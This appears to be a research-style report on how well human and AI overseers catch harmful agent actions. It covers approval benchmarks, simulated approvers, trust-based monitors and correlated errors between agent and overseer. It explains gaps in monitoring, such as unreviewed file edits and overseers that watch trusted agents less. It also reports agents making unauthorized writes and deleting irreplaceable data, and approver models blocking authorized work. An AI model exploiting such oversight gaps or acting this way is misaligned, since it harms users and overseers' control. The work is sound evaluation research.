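| Study | What people judged | Share that was harmful or wrong | Caught | False alarms |
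|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shell commands | One prompt per session | 14% | Not given |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with silent defects | One task in three, plus one in three with visible defects | 39% | Not given |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers from a web agent | Half | 54% | 0% to 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Everyday actions | Seven in 18 | 60% | 6% |
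| Hossain and colleagues | Requests with hidden or open harm | Half | 45% to 76% | 8% to 14% |

Detection rates depend on the kind of error, most clearly among silent defects, where they range from 8% to 75%. They also depend on the interface, at least when a better one gives people facts they lacked before. They probably also change during long sessions and after failures, but the evidence for this is weaker.

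The catch rate in Anthropic's experiment may be low partly because errors were rare, whereas the other studies put errors in a third or more of their trials. In most of the other studies, judging the agent was also the participants' main job, while Anthropic's prompts interrupted other work. Both differences make Anthropic's experiment closer to a programmer's ordinary day. But its testers had less to lose than a real programmer, so people working on their own projects may catch more than 14%.

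All of these averages are below 80%, the break-even detection rate for the hypothetical Agents A and B, so B would do less harm than A at any of them. An evaluator who needs a detection rate for human overseers should therefore try several, including a low one, and use results for errors like those the agent makes.

### Two agents with the same error rate

Suppose Agents C and D each make ten harmful errors per 100 tasks, and a person reviews all their work. Eight of C's errors are visible and two are silent, while D makes two visible errors and eight silent ones. The reviewer catches 39% of silent errors, the average in *Looks Fine to Me*, and 95% of visible ones, which is an assumption. The number of errors that get through per 100 tasks is then

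Agent C: 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.61 = 1.6

Agent D: 2 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.61 = 5.0

D does about three times as much harm as C, although a test without an overseer would give them the same score. The reviewer is equally careful with both agents but catches 84% of C's errors and only 50% of D's. C would have to make about 31 errors per 100 tasks, with the same mix of error types, to do as much harm as D does with ten.

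The size of the gap depends on how hard the silent errors are to find. The table uses the experiment's average rate and the lowest and highest rates for individual tasks.

| Silent errors caught | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| 39% | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The distinction also affects how much improving an agent helps. Developers can most easily fix the errors that tests reveal. If C's developer removed seven of its eight visible errors, C would make three errors per 100 tasks instead of ten, a fall of 70%. But the reviewer would have caught nearly all of those seven, so the errors that get through would fall only from 1.6 to 1.3, or by about a fifth.

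## Simulated users and approvers in agent benchmarks

Hiring people to oversee thousands of benchmark runs would be slow and expensive, so designers often have a program play the part.

### How HAS-Bench scores safety

HAS-Bench has 397 tasks in retail, telecoms, airline bookings, coding, research and bargaining. GPT-4.1 simulates the human, who answers questions through a clarification channel, comments on drafts through a feedback channel and rules on proposed actions through a control channel. Wu and colleagues turned these channels on and off to find out what each contributes.

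The safety measure covers 35 tasks that involve sensitive or irreversible actions. Each subject area has a list of protected actions. After each run, a program checks a log to see whether the simulated human had approved every protected action the agent took. The table shows the safety results with GPT-4.1 as the agent, along with its average task score, which includes partial credit for unfinished work.

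| Open channels | Safe tasks | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification only | 51% | 42.2 |
| Feedback only | 54% | 44.9 |
| Control only | 100% | 38.6 |
| All three | 97% | 47.4 |

The scoring rule explains much of the difference between 51% and 100%. Only a decision in the control channel counts as approval, so when that channel is closed, the agent counts as safe only if it takes no protected action. If a customer answered a clarifying question with "yes, cancel it", the log would show no approval. When the channel is open, the agent can make any protected action count as safe by getting permission first. The safety rate therefore measures whether the agent asks, assuming an overseer detection rate of 1.

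An agent can get permission for everything it does and still do the wrong thing. The channel combination with perfect safety also had the lowest task score of the seven that Wu and colleagues tried.

### Whether the simulated human can approve harm

When the agent requests permission, the software pauses the agent and sends the request to a simulated human, played by GPT-4.1. The software turns GPT-4.1's reply into a decision, such as approve, deny, stop or take over. It then records the decision in the log and the agent's memory, and the agent resumes.

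The prompt for these replies describes a character's risk tolerance, assertiveness and cooperativeness. Each task also gives the character a goal, private information and instructions, which can include conditions for refusing. GPT-4.1 can therefore refuse a harmful request, but it can also approve one by mistake.

In one HAS-Bench task, a customer wants to move to the cheapest economy flights, but an agent working alone kept the customer in business class. If the agent had asked for approval of that booking and the simulated customer had overlooked the cabin, the run would have counted as safe under the rule for protected actions. The wrong booking would still have lowered the task score.

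Wu and colleagues don't publish the control prompt or the share of requests that were approved, so readers can't work out the simulated human's detection rate. The benchmark logs every decision, so the designers could calculate the rate if they also labelled which requests were harmful.

HAS-Bench also defines an action safety rate, which could catch some of these errors. A language model classifies each of the agent's actions as safe or unsafe in context, and a single unsafe action fails the run. A refund that breaks company policy could fail this test even if the simulated human approved it. But the measure has a similar weakness, because it depends on how many errors the judging model catches.

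The simulation also doesn't model fatigue from approval requests. The character's patience affects its answers to clarifying questions and its feedback, but not its answers to approval requests. On coding tasks, a language model gave the agent's approval requests an average score of 0.15, on a scale from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (well justified). A real programmer who received so many unnecessary requests might stop reading them.

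### Changing the simulated person's habits

Wu and colleagues wrote three characters for each subject area. The coding characters are a passive novice, a senior reviewer who gives detailed comments, and an impatient "speed hacker". The tasks, permissions and private information were the same for all three characters. The table shows the difference between the agent's success rates with the character it did best with and the one it did worst with.

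| Subject area | Difference in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | 63.0 |
| Research | 33.4 |
| Coding | 21.8 |
| Airline | 6.5 |
| Retail | 3.7 |
| Telecoms | 2.6 |

The simulated human's share of the steps changed by at most four percentage points, so the characters differed mainly in what they contributed rather than how much. Wu and colleagues do not report safety for each character, so the results don't show whether the speed hacker approves commands that the senior reviewer would refuse. The listed differences between characters are in assertiveness, cooperativeness and patience. They don't include risk tolerance, which might matter most for approvals.

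A more active simulated human did not always help. In another test on coding and research tasks, the simulated human volunteered information at a fixed point in the run. The agent then solved 27 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 13 it had previously solved. A language model reviewed those 13 failures and attributed seven to information that came too early and six to redundant or distracting information.

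Wu and colleagues also tried different models as the simulated human on 60 of the tasks. The agent, GPT-4.1, solved 15.0% of them alone, 26.7% with GPT-4.1 as the human, 30.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, 33.3% with GPT-4.1 mini and 40.0% with DeepSeek-V3. The gain from adding a simulated human therefore ranged from 11.7 to 25.0 percentage points, though some of that variation could be chance in a sample this small. The comparison covers only task success, so it doesn't show whether the safety rate would change.

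### A new customer changes the safety result

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, found that replacing a simulated customer can change a safety result considerably. They used τ-Knowledge, an extension of τ-bench in which an agent serves a bank's customers and looks up the bank's rules in a large collection of documents. The agent must verify a customer's identity before changing any records. A change made before that check is an unauthorized write, and the unauthorized-write rate is the share of tasks with at least one.

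In the original measurements, GPT-4o mini simulated the customer for Qwen3.5-Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the customer for another copy of the same model. Lim and colleagues then repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the customer for both agents. They also tested each agent with skill files, which are written instructions about the bank's procedures.

| Agent | Simulated customer | Rate without skill files | Rate with skill files |
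|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | GPT-4o mini | 32.0% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.4% | 11.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.7% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 15.6% |

Haiku and Qwen seemed about equally careless with the original customers, but when both had the same customer, Haiku's rate without skill files was four times Qwen's. Using the same customer also removed the apparent benefit of skill files for Qwen. Each rate comes from fewer than 100 tasks, so Haiku's rise from 34.7% to 41.7% could easily be chance, but Qwen's fall is too large to explain that way.

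Lim and colleagues explain the difference by how the customer handles the identity check. An agent can make an unauthorized write if the conversation reaches a write before the check is finished, and the customer influences whether that happens. Some simulated customers, for example, volunteer the necessary details. A weaker customer model handles the check poorly, so more conversations reach a write while the customer is still unverified. This fits Qwen's results. A stronger customer did not lower Haiku's rate, possibly because Haiku's original customer was already a more capable model than GPT-4o mini.

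Agents can also avoid unauthorized writes by making little progress on their tasks. Gemma-4, a small model that Lim and colleagues ran locally, made 0.33 changes per task, compared with 4.67 for Haiku. In one task, Gemma-4 looked up the same customer 27 times.

This experiment varied the customer's behavior, not an overseer's detection rate. The agents could change records without approval, so replacing the customer changed h, the number of harmful actions attempted. An evaluator who tests agents with different simulated customers may therefore mistake differences between the customers for differences between the agents. Lim and colleagues recommend reporting which simulator was used and using the same one in every comparison.

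They also tested an automatic overseer, a rule that intercepts any write before the identity check and prompts the agent to verify the customer first. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, none of 467 write calls went through before verification. Without the rule, 4.3% of tasks had an unauthorized write. The agent's success rate was 49.0% with the rule and 46.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule detects this one error 100% of the time because it can look up whether the identity check has happened. It would not detect a transfer of a verified customer's money to the wrong account.

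An alternative design made the check part of a fixed sequence of stages, such as greeting, verification and execution. It left the rate at 4.4% because the software sometimes misidentified the agent's stage, which could let a write skip the check. In the residual-harm formula, this design had a low q because the harmful actions never reached the overseer.

### An overseer whose attention varies

The simulated humans in HAS-Bench respond to every request. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) built an overseer that watches only some of an agent's work. The agent receives short requests such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam", along with a list of three items. It should act if only one item fits the request and ask a question otherwise. It usually fails by asking an unnecessary question, which only wastes time.

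The overseer has a trust score, t, and watches each episode with probability

min(1, 2b(1 − t))

where b is its attention budget. If it watches an episode without a failure, t rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.95. If it sees a failure, it intervenes and t drops to zero. Episodes it doesn't watch leave t unchanged. Zavattari and colleagues set b to 0.5, which makes the probability simply 1 − t, and started t at 0.5.

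| Clean episodes watched | Trust (t) | Chance of watching the next episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Because the overseer watches less and less often, it needs about 23 episodes on average to make five clean observations. After that, it has a 5% chance of watching each episode. If the agent then began to fail every time, the overseer would miss 19 failures on average before it saw one. It would be certain to watch the next episode, but its chance of watching would return to 5% after ten clean observations, which would take about 29 episodes.

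The detection rate therefore depends on the agent's own record. If the agent fails at a constant rate and its failures are independent, the rules imply these long-run averages:

| Episodes in which the agent fails | Failures caught | Failures missed per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 7.6 |
| 30% | 49% | 15.2 |
| 10% | 12% | 8.8 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.9 |

This overseer misses more failures from an agent that fails in 10% of episodes than from one that fails in 50%. This could not happen if the detection rate were fixed and both agents sent the same share of their errors for review. It happens here because the overseer trusts the better agent more and so watches it less.

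The published results show the same effect. Zavattari and colleagues altered the internal computations of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, so that it asked fewer unnecessary questions. They tested it on three sets of 200 episodes.

| | Failures | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 272 | 204 (75%) | 68 |
| After the change | 57 | 11 (19%) | 46 |

Failures fell by 79%, but missed failures fell by only 32%. The prevalence effect in people has a similar consequence, although this overseer misses failures because it isn't watching, not because it doesn't recognize them.

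The study's main score is the overseer's burden, which is the number of episodes it watches plus twice the number of interventions it makes. Failures that nobody watches do not add to this score, so an overseer that looked away could make an agent appear better. Zavattari and colleagues therefore also report the total number of failures.

The random choice of which episodes to watch makes the burden score unstable. For one set of 200 episodes, the reduction in burden ranged from 45% to 95% when only the overseer's random numbers changed. One observed failure resets trust to zero, so whether the overseer happens to watch a failed episode can affect many later episodes.

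This overseer is a simple model of a person whose attention drifts. When it watches, it applies a rule that has access to the right answer, so it never misjudges what it sees. It misses failures only when it isn't watching, so it is as likely to miss a blatant failure as a subtle one. Zavattari and colleagues did not test the trust formula against the behaviour of real supervisors.

### An overseer that learns when to check

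In Zavattari and colleagues' model, attention depends only on what the overseer has seen before. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the overseer learn which situations deserve attention. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead.

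In Overman and Bayati's game, even an alert human can't stop an agent that doesn't ask. They chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention would be too costly or impossible. In our terms, the agent's choices determine q and the human's choices largely determine d, and both can change as the players learn.

One test used a grid with patches of lava. The underlying agent had learned its route before the lava appeared, so its usual path ran through it. The human didn't know the goal and could only choose at random among moves that avoided the lava. After training, the agent asked and the human oversaw only near the lava, and the agent reached its goal without touching it. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the agent and the human in office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and report fewer safety violations.

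Overman and Bayati prove that, when the agent and the human share a reward that penalizes both unsafe actions and oversight, some safe pair of strategies needs the least oversight. Neither player can reduce oversight further by changing strategy alone without making the result less safe. But both could also settle into ignoring the danger. If the agent never asks and the human never checks, neither gains by being the only one to change, because asking without checking, or checking without asking, takes time or effort and prevents nothing. The game's rules allow this outcome, though the players in the lava test avoided it.

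The two models suit different purposes. The Oversight Game can help designers figure out how an agent and an overseer could divide the work. It is a poor guide to how people behave by default, because its overseer faces the same dangers repeatedly and learns from the results. By contrast, a programmer who approves shell commands may never see the same dangerous command twice.

### Building an overseer with a set miss rate

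To test an agent at a chosen detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, an evaluator can write a simple program to act as the overseer. The evaluator first labels which actions in each task are harmful. When the agent asks for approval, the program looks up the action's label and blocks a harmful action with probability d and a harmless one with probability f.

The program should store and reuse its decisions so that an agent can't get a harmful action through by repeating the same request until the overseer misses it. The evaluator can give each harmful action a random number between 0 and 1 and block the action if its number is below the detection rate, d. If the evaluator reuses these numbers at several detection rates, any request blocked at a d of 0.5 will also be blocked at 0.8. This reduces random variation in the comparison, although the agent may behave differently after a refusal.

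Small benchmarks would still need several runs. Suppose each of HAS-Bench's 35 safety tasks contained one harmful request and the overseer had an 80% chance of detecting it. On average, 80% of the tasks would end safely, but single runs would often range from about 66% to 91%.

Telling a language model to be careless is a less reliable way to set its miss rate. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a study called RealUserSim, in which the same instructions about behaviour affected models very differently, with signs of role-playing ranging from 0% to 19.4%. An instruction to overlook one error in five could also produce a different miss rate in each model.

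HAS-Bench could accommodate such a program because its software handles control decisions separately from the tasks. Its safety rule would also have to change so that a harmful action counts as unsafe even when the overseer approves it.

### Random misses and misses that depend on the error

The simple overseer misses harmful actions at random, so each one has the same chance of getting through. People miss some problems more often than others. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.

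A more realistic overseer would have a separate detection rate for each error. As in signal detection theory, the simulation could draw a suspicion score for each action from a distribution with a higher mean for blatant errors than for subtle ones. The overseer would then block every action that scores above a set threshold.

When an evaluator repeats each task, it matters a lot whether the overseer's misses occur at random or on the same tasks every time. Suppose an agent makes one harmful request in each task and repeats it in every run. One overseer has an independent 80% chance of stopping the request each time. Another always stops the request in 80% of the tasks and never stops it in the rest. The table shows the expected results over five runs.

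| | Random misses | Misses that depend on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks safe in all five runs | 33% | 80% |
| Tasks safe in at least one run | 99.97% | 80% |

Some benchmarks, including τ-bench, measure reliability by whether an agent succeeds in all of several runs. If an evaluator applied this standard to safety, the same agent could score either 33% or 80% with the same average detection rate.

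Evaluators would need to test people on the same errors to get realistic miss rates for each type of error. Without that data, they can still try several patterns of misses and see whether the agents' ranking changes.

### How closely simulated users match people

Tests with a simulated overseer predict real-world safety only if the overseer makes similar decisions to a person. Research on simulated users gives some reason to doubt that it does. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the customer role on τ-bench, keeping the agent and the grader the same. According to the summary in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, the simulators were too cooperative, too similar in style and never realistically frustrated, which inflated the agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* also concludes that simulated users are unreliable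 stand-ins for people.

The instructions in τ-bench may contribute to this. The simulated customer ends the conversation only once its goal is met, so it never gives up out of annoyance as a real customer might.

Simulated people can also know more than the people they represent. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated users answered questions more accurately than real participants and revealed knowledge that their characters should not have had. A language model playing a novice programmer might therefore recognize the danger in a command that a real novice would approve.

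A simulated overseer may lower the detection rate by being too cooperative and agreeing to a harmful request, or raise it by knowing too much and catching errors that most people would miss. We can't tell which effect is larger without measuring the overseer's decisions.

*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions, reports a more encouraging result. Four people read pairs of sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they could not reliably tell the two apart. But a simulated user can sound as human as a real one and still make a different decision about a command that deletes a database. A reader might not notice the difference, because one error that the user missed would hardly affect the impression left by a whole session.

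RealUserSim has the same limitation. It scores simulated users on features such as tone, style and pacing, and it studies "how users communicate rather than what they decide".

To validate a simulated overseer, researchers could give it and a group of people the same approval requests, some of them harmful. They could then compare detection rates for each kind of error, and false-alarm rates, early and late in a session. Zavattari and colleagues ran a partial version of this test, in which an independent annotator judged 60 episodes and agreed with the overseer's rule at 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the annotator had to judge every episode, the test could not show how often a busy supervisor would have looked.

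## Language models as overseers

A person's detection rate depends on the kind of error, the interface and perhaps the length of the session. A language model doesn't get tired, and evaluators can give it the same requests many times to measure how often it objects. But recent tests suggest that its detection rate, d, also varies greatly with the errors it has to catch, so a rate measured with one agent may not apply to another.

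### A supervisor that may replace one action

ReplayRCA (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) measures how much damage a supervising model prevents in a simulated online shop. The agents are small language models that refund late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain facts that are easy to overlook. In one kind of task, a memo with an innocuous title changes the promised delivery dates for a strike period, so an agent that skips it may refund the wrong amount.

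The supervisors watched 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent had repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts. They also restarted each run five times and dropped those whose outcome often changed.

In each run, the supervisor can replace one of the agent's irreversible actions with its own. To measure the effect, the software restores the shop to its state just before that action, carries out the substitute and lets the same agent finish the task. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action as a placebo. If four of five runs succeed after the substitute and one of five after the placebo, the supervisor's effect is 60 percentage points.

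The placebo is needed because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the software restarted failed runs at random steps with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, and a supervisor would otherwise get credit for those successes. The scoring also deducts 5 points for each intervention, whether or not it helps. The net score is the average over all 87 runs.

| Supervisor | Net score | Failing runs in which it intervened | Effect on failing runs | False alarms |
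|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 |

The top two scores were too close to tell apart, and only three of the ten pairwise differences between supervisors were statistically reliable. The supervisors' ranking stayed the same when Canale and Soulis changed the charge to 0, 10 or 20 points.

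All five supervisors intervened in at least 95% of the failing runs, but they raised the agents' success rate by only 31 to 46 points. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run and only three successful ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.6, yet it prevented the least damage. Gemini 3.8 Flash prevented the most, with a lower d′ of about 3.1. Detection rates measure only whether a supervisor notices a problem, but a supervisor that replaces actions also has to find a better one.

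False alarms did almost no harm in this shop. The supervisor usually replaced the agent's refund or e-mail with its own, and the agent still completed the task. But 71% of the runs were on track to fail, far more than most employers would tolerate. If only 1% were, about nine in ten of Gemini's interventions would be unnecessary, and the 5-point penalties would cancel nearly all of the benefit.

A supervisor could also have scored well just by recognizing which agent it was watching. All the failures came from three weaker agents, and 18 of the 25 successes came from a stronger one. To check for this, Canale and Soulis showed four of the supervisors six more successes by the weaker agents. Across all the successful runs, the supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker agents' runs and 18% of the stronger agent's. A supervisor that relied on the agent's identity would have raised false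 alarms more often on the weaker agents' runs.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also tested 13 models on diagnosis. Each model read the full transcripts of the 62 failing runs, was told that the runs had failed, and proposed one corrected action at any step. The software measured the effect in the same way. Four models did both tasks.

| Model | Effect when diagnosing | Effect when supervising |
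|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a reliable difference, of 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). It was among the best at explaining failures but the weakest at preventing them, so a model's skill at explaining failures may be a poor basis for choosing it as a supervisor.

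GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions suggest a reason for the gap. On failing runs, 81% of them made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. GPT-6.1 Sol also tended to intervene early, so the agent could repeat its mistake after the supervisor had used its one intervention. Having fewer steps to choose from during live supervision doesn't explain the gap, because 90% of the model's valid diagnoses named a step where it could also have intervened live.

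This result comes from one model in one simulated shop, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. Supervisors allowed several interventions might also rank differently.

The diagnosis tests also show how much a model's performance can depend on its settings. When Claude Haiku 5.5 reasoned for about twelve times as long, its effect rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points. GPT-6.1 Sol gained only 4.5 points from a similar increase, which could be chance. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs twice, its average effect changed by only 3.5 points, but its effect on individual runs changed by an average of 21 points. An overseer's decisions about individual actions can therefore be unstable even when its average performance is fairly stable. Companies also update the models they serve online, so a measured rate may not apply to the next version.

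### Agreement with the approver a model replaces

Another way to assess a model approver is to compare its decisions with those of the approver it would replace. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram did this in *The Agent Knew* (2026) for a system that uses an agent's internal computations to estimate whether its next action is unauthorized. The first time the system flags an action, it steers the agent towards a different one. After that, it sends each flagged action to an approver.

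The approver in the main experiments was a program that applied each scenario's permission rule. Fayyazi and colleagues later gave 521 of the logged requests to a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which agreed with the program on 61% of them. Since no person made the reference decisions, the 61% doesn't measure how often the model would agree with people.

It also provides little evidence about how many harmful actions the model would miss. The model denied 139 requests that the program had approved, because its instructions were to deny anything unclear. It approved 65 that the program had denied, but these were reads and messages that the program denies by default, and none turned out to be unsafe. The disagreements would mostly have prevented useful work. In the worst case, one agent would have completed 85% of its authorized tasks instead of 99.5%.

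Models may often be too cautious in this kind of task. According to *DelegationBench* (2026), the models in SteerBench-Work wrongly held up authorized work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

Fayyazi and colleagues then let the model refer unclear requests to the original approver, which stood in for a person. The model referred 25% of 608 requests, and the estimated loss of authorized work almost disappeared. It approved no harmful action on 87 requests that no model approver had seen before. These estimates come from saved requests, not live runs.

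High agreement with people isn't necessarily a good sign either. In Anthropic's experiment, the approver made the same decision as the paid testers on only 23% of the dangerous commands. When they disagreed, it was almost always because the approver blocked a command that the testers approved.

### Why AmPermBench found so many misses

Anthropic's own test of its two-stage classifier found that it missed 17% of harmful actions. In AmPermBench, a set of 128 ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote, 81% of unauthorized actions went ahead (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). The rate was higher in AmPermBench mainly because many of the actions never reached the classifier, and those that did were harder to judge.

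| | Unauthorized actions | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 27 | 64 (70%) |
| File edits, which skip review | 51 | 0 | 51 (100%) |
| All | 142 | 27 | 115 (81%) |

In the formula for residual harm, q is 91/142, or 0.64, and d is 27/91, or 0.30, so the share of actions that goes ahead is 1 − qd, or 81%. If the classifier had caught 83% of the actions it reviewed, as in Anthropic's test, 47% would still have gone ahead because of the file edits. If it had reviewed every action but caught only 30%, 70% would have gone ahead. Both the file edits and the harder decisions increased the share that went ahead, but the harder decisions increased it more.

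Anthropic lets agents edit files in the project folder without review because programmers can inspect and undo such edits. In AmPermBench, some of those files recorded the state of a working system. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data, it often edited the record directly. These edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in that group of tasks. In the branch-deletion tasks, the agents used ordinary commands, which the classifier reviewed, but it missed 17 of 22 unauthorized actions.

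The two tests also chose their harmful actions differently. The 17% comes from 52 actions, all of which someone had already refused or flagged. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) calls these a curated set, but Ji and colleagues describe the 17% as a result from production traffic. The forbidden targets in AmPermBench are deliberately harder to recognize.

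The classifier seemed to respond to how sweeping an action looked. It missed 94% of unauthorized actions when the user had named a single target and 78% when the request covered a wide range, although differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. A command that deletes a single branch looks routine, even if the branch belongs to a colleague. *Intent Contracts* (2026) points to the further difficulty that, without the agent's explanation, the classifier has to infer from the command how the agent understood the request.

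Overall, the approver made little difference to these tasks. Agents completed 32.8% of them safely with it and 29.7% without it.

Detection rates in other tests of this design ranged from 3.9%, which Wu and colleagues measured with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, to about 94%. An evaluator who applied the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's test to AmPermBench would underestimate the harm almost fivefold.

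### Whether models lose vigilance

The human vigilance decrement depends on attention and physiology. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), it has no obvious equivalent in a language model, which keeps no internal state between calls. If software makes a new call to the model for each approval request, the thousandth call differs from the first only in the text the model receives. In Anthropic's experiment with testers, the approver's detection rate did not fall during the sessions.

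The transcript an overseer reads often gets longer as a run goes on, and errors may be harder to find in a long transcript. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, using runs from programming, computer use and science. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The benchmark scored the run as solved.

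Human annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run. Rahman and colleagues then asked six leading models of early 2026 to find it. At best, a model found it in 26.8% of the programming runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed at all, but each of them either flagged too many correct runs or missed too many failures.

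*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar decline with length, averaged over seven models and two other collections of failed runs. Three annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, but only one in each run was the critical error that the models had to name. Agents later repaired more than half of the errors. Longer runs contained more errors on average, and the paper suggests that this caused the decline by giving the models more wrong answers to choose from.

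A model that guessed at random would also show this decline, picking the right step 5% of the time in a 20-step run and 0.5% in a 200-step run. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model attends less to later steps. The decline also isn't universal. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-7B, and found no clear relation between run length and accuracy in one set of failures, though very long runs were harder in another.

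Finding the exact step is also a stricter test than most overseers face. A judge that names step 31 when the annotators chose step 30 gets no credit, but an overseer that blocks the action at step 31 may still prevent the harm. In the simulated shop, the supervisors intervened in nearly all of the failing runs, which averaged 66 steps.

A direct test for a vigilance decrement would place the same harmful action early in some transcripts and late in other, similar ones, then compare detection rates. The studies of transcript length compare different runs, which also differ in difficulty.

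Training an overseer may help more than using a larger model. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on their annotated runs. It located first mistakes more accurately than all six larger models, and its errors were more evenly split between false alarms and misses.

Models can also drift from their instructions and repeat themselves in long outputs, as *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) describes for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The same problems might affect an overseer that reasons at length before each decision, but the study doesn't measure error detection.

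### When the agent and the overseer make the same mistake

An overseer with a steady average detection rate may still catch far fewer of one agent's errors than another's. Suppose an agent wrongly interprets "clean up old branches" to include branches on the server, and deletes them. If the overseer interprets the request the same way, it will not flag the deletion as an error.

Suppose a test contains 100 ambiguous instructions, each paired with a harmful action, and the overseer misreads 20 of them. If it stops 95% of the harmful actions paired with the 80 instructions it reads correctly and none of the others, its average detection rate is 76%.

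Agent E also misreads 20 of the instructions, and 15 of them are ones that the overseer misreads in the same way. The chance that the overseer misreads an instruction, given that the agent has, is

P(overseer misreads | agent misreads) = P(both misread) / P(agent misreads) = 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

The overseer therefore detects 0.95 × (1 − 0.75), or about 24%, of Agent E's errors. Agent F misreads 60 instructions, but its errors overlap with the overseer's only as often as expected by chance.

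| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the agent misreads | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, instructions the overseer also misreads | 15 | 12 |
| Detection rate on the agent's errors | 24% | 76% |
| Harmful actions that take effect | 15.3 | 14.4 |

Agent F makes three times as many errors as Agent E but does slightly less harm under this overseer. An evaluator who used the average detection rate of 76% for both agents would expect only 4.8 harmful actions from Agent E.

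There is evidence that language models do share errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 94%, k is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67, and both are wrong on 7% of questions. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 70% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues' version of k counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and also uses the probability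 each model gives to each answer.

They then had nine models grade other models' written exam answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because accurate judges resemble accurate models, but the correlations remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

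Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, replacing both the agent and the overseer with better models could reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder for the overseer to catch. However, the study used exam questions, which are very different from approval requests, and its judges were much weaker than today's leading models.

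Evidence from agents is less direct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the agent in AmPermBench and the model behind Anthropic's classifier, so shared misreadings may have contributed to the misses. Ji and colleagues tested no other agent, so their results can't show whether this happened.

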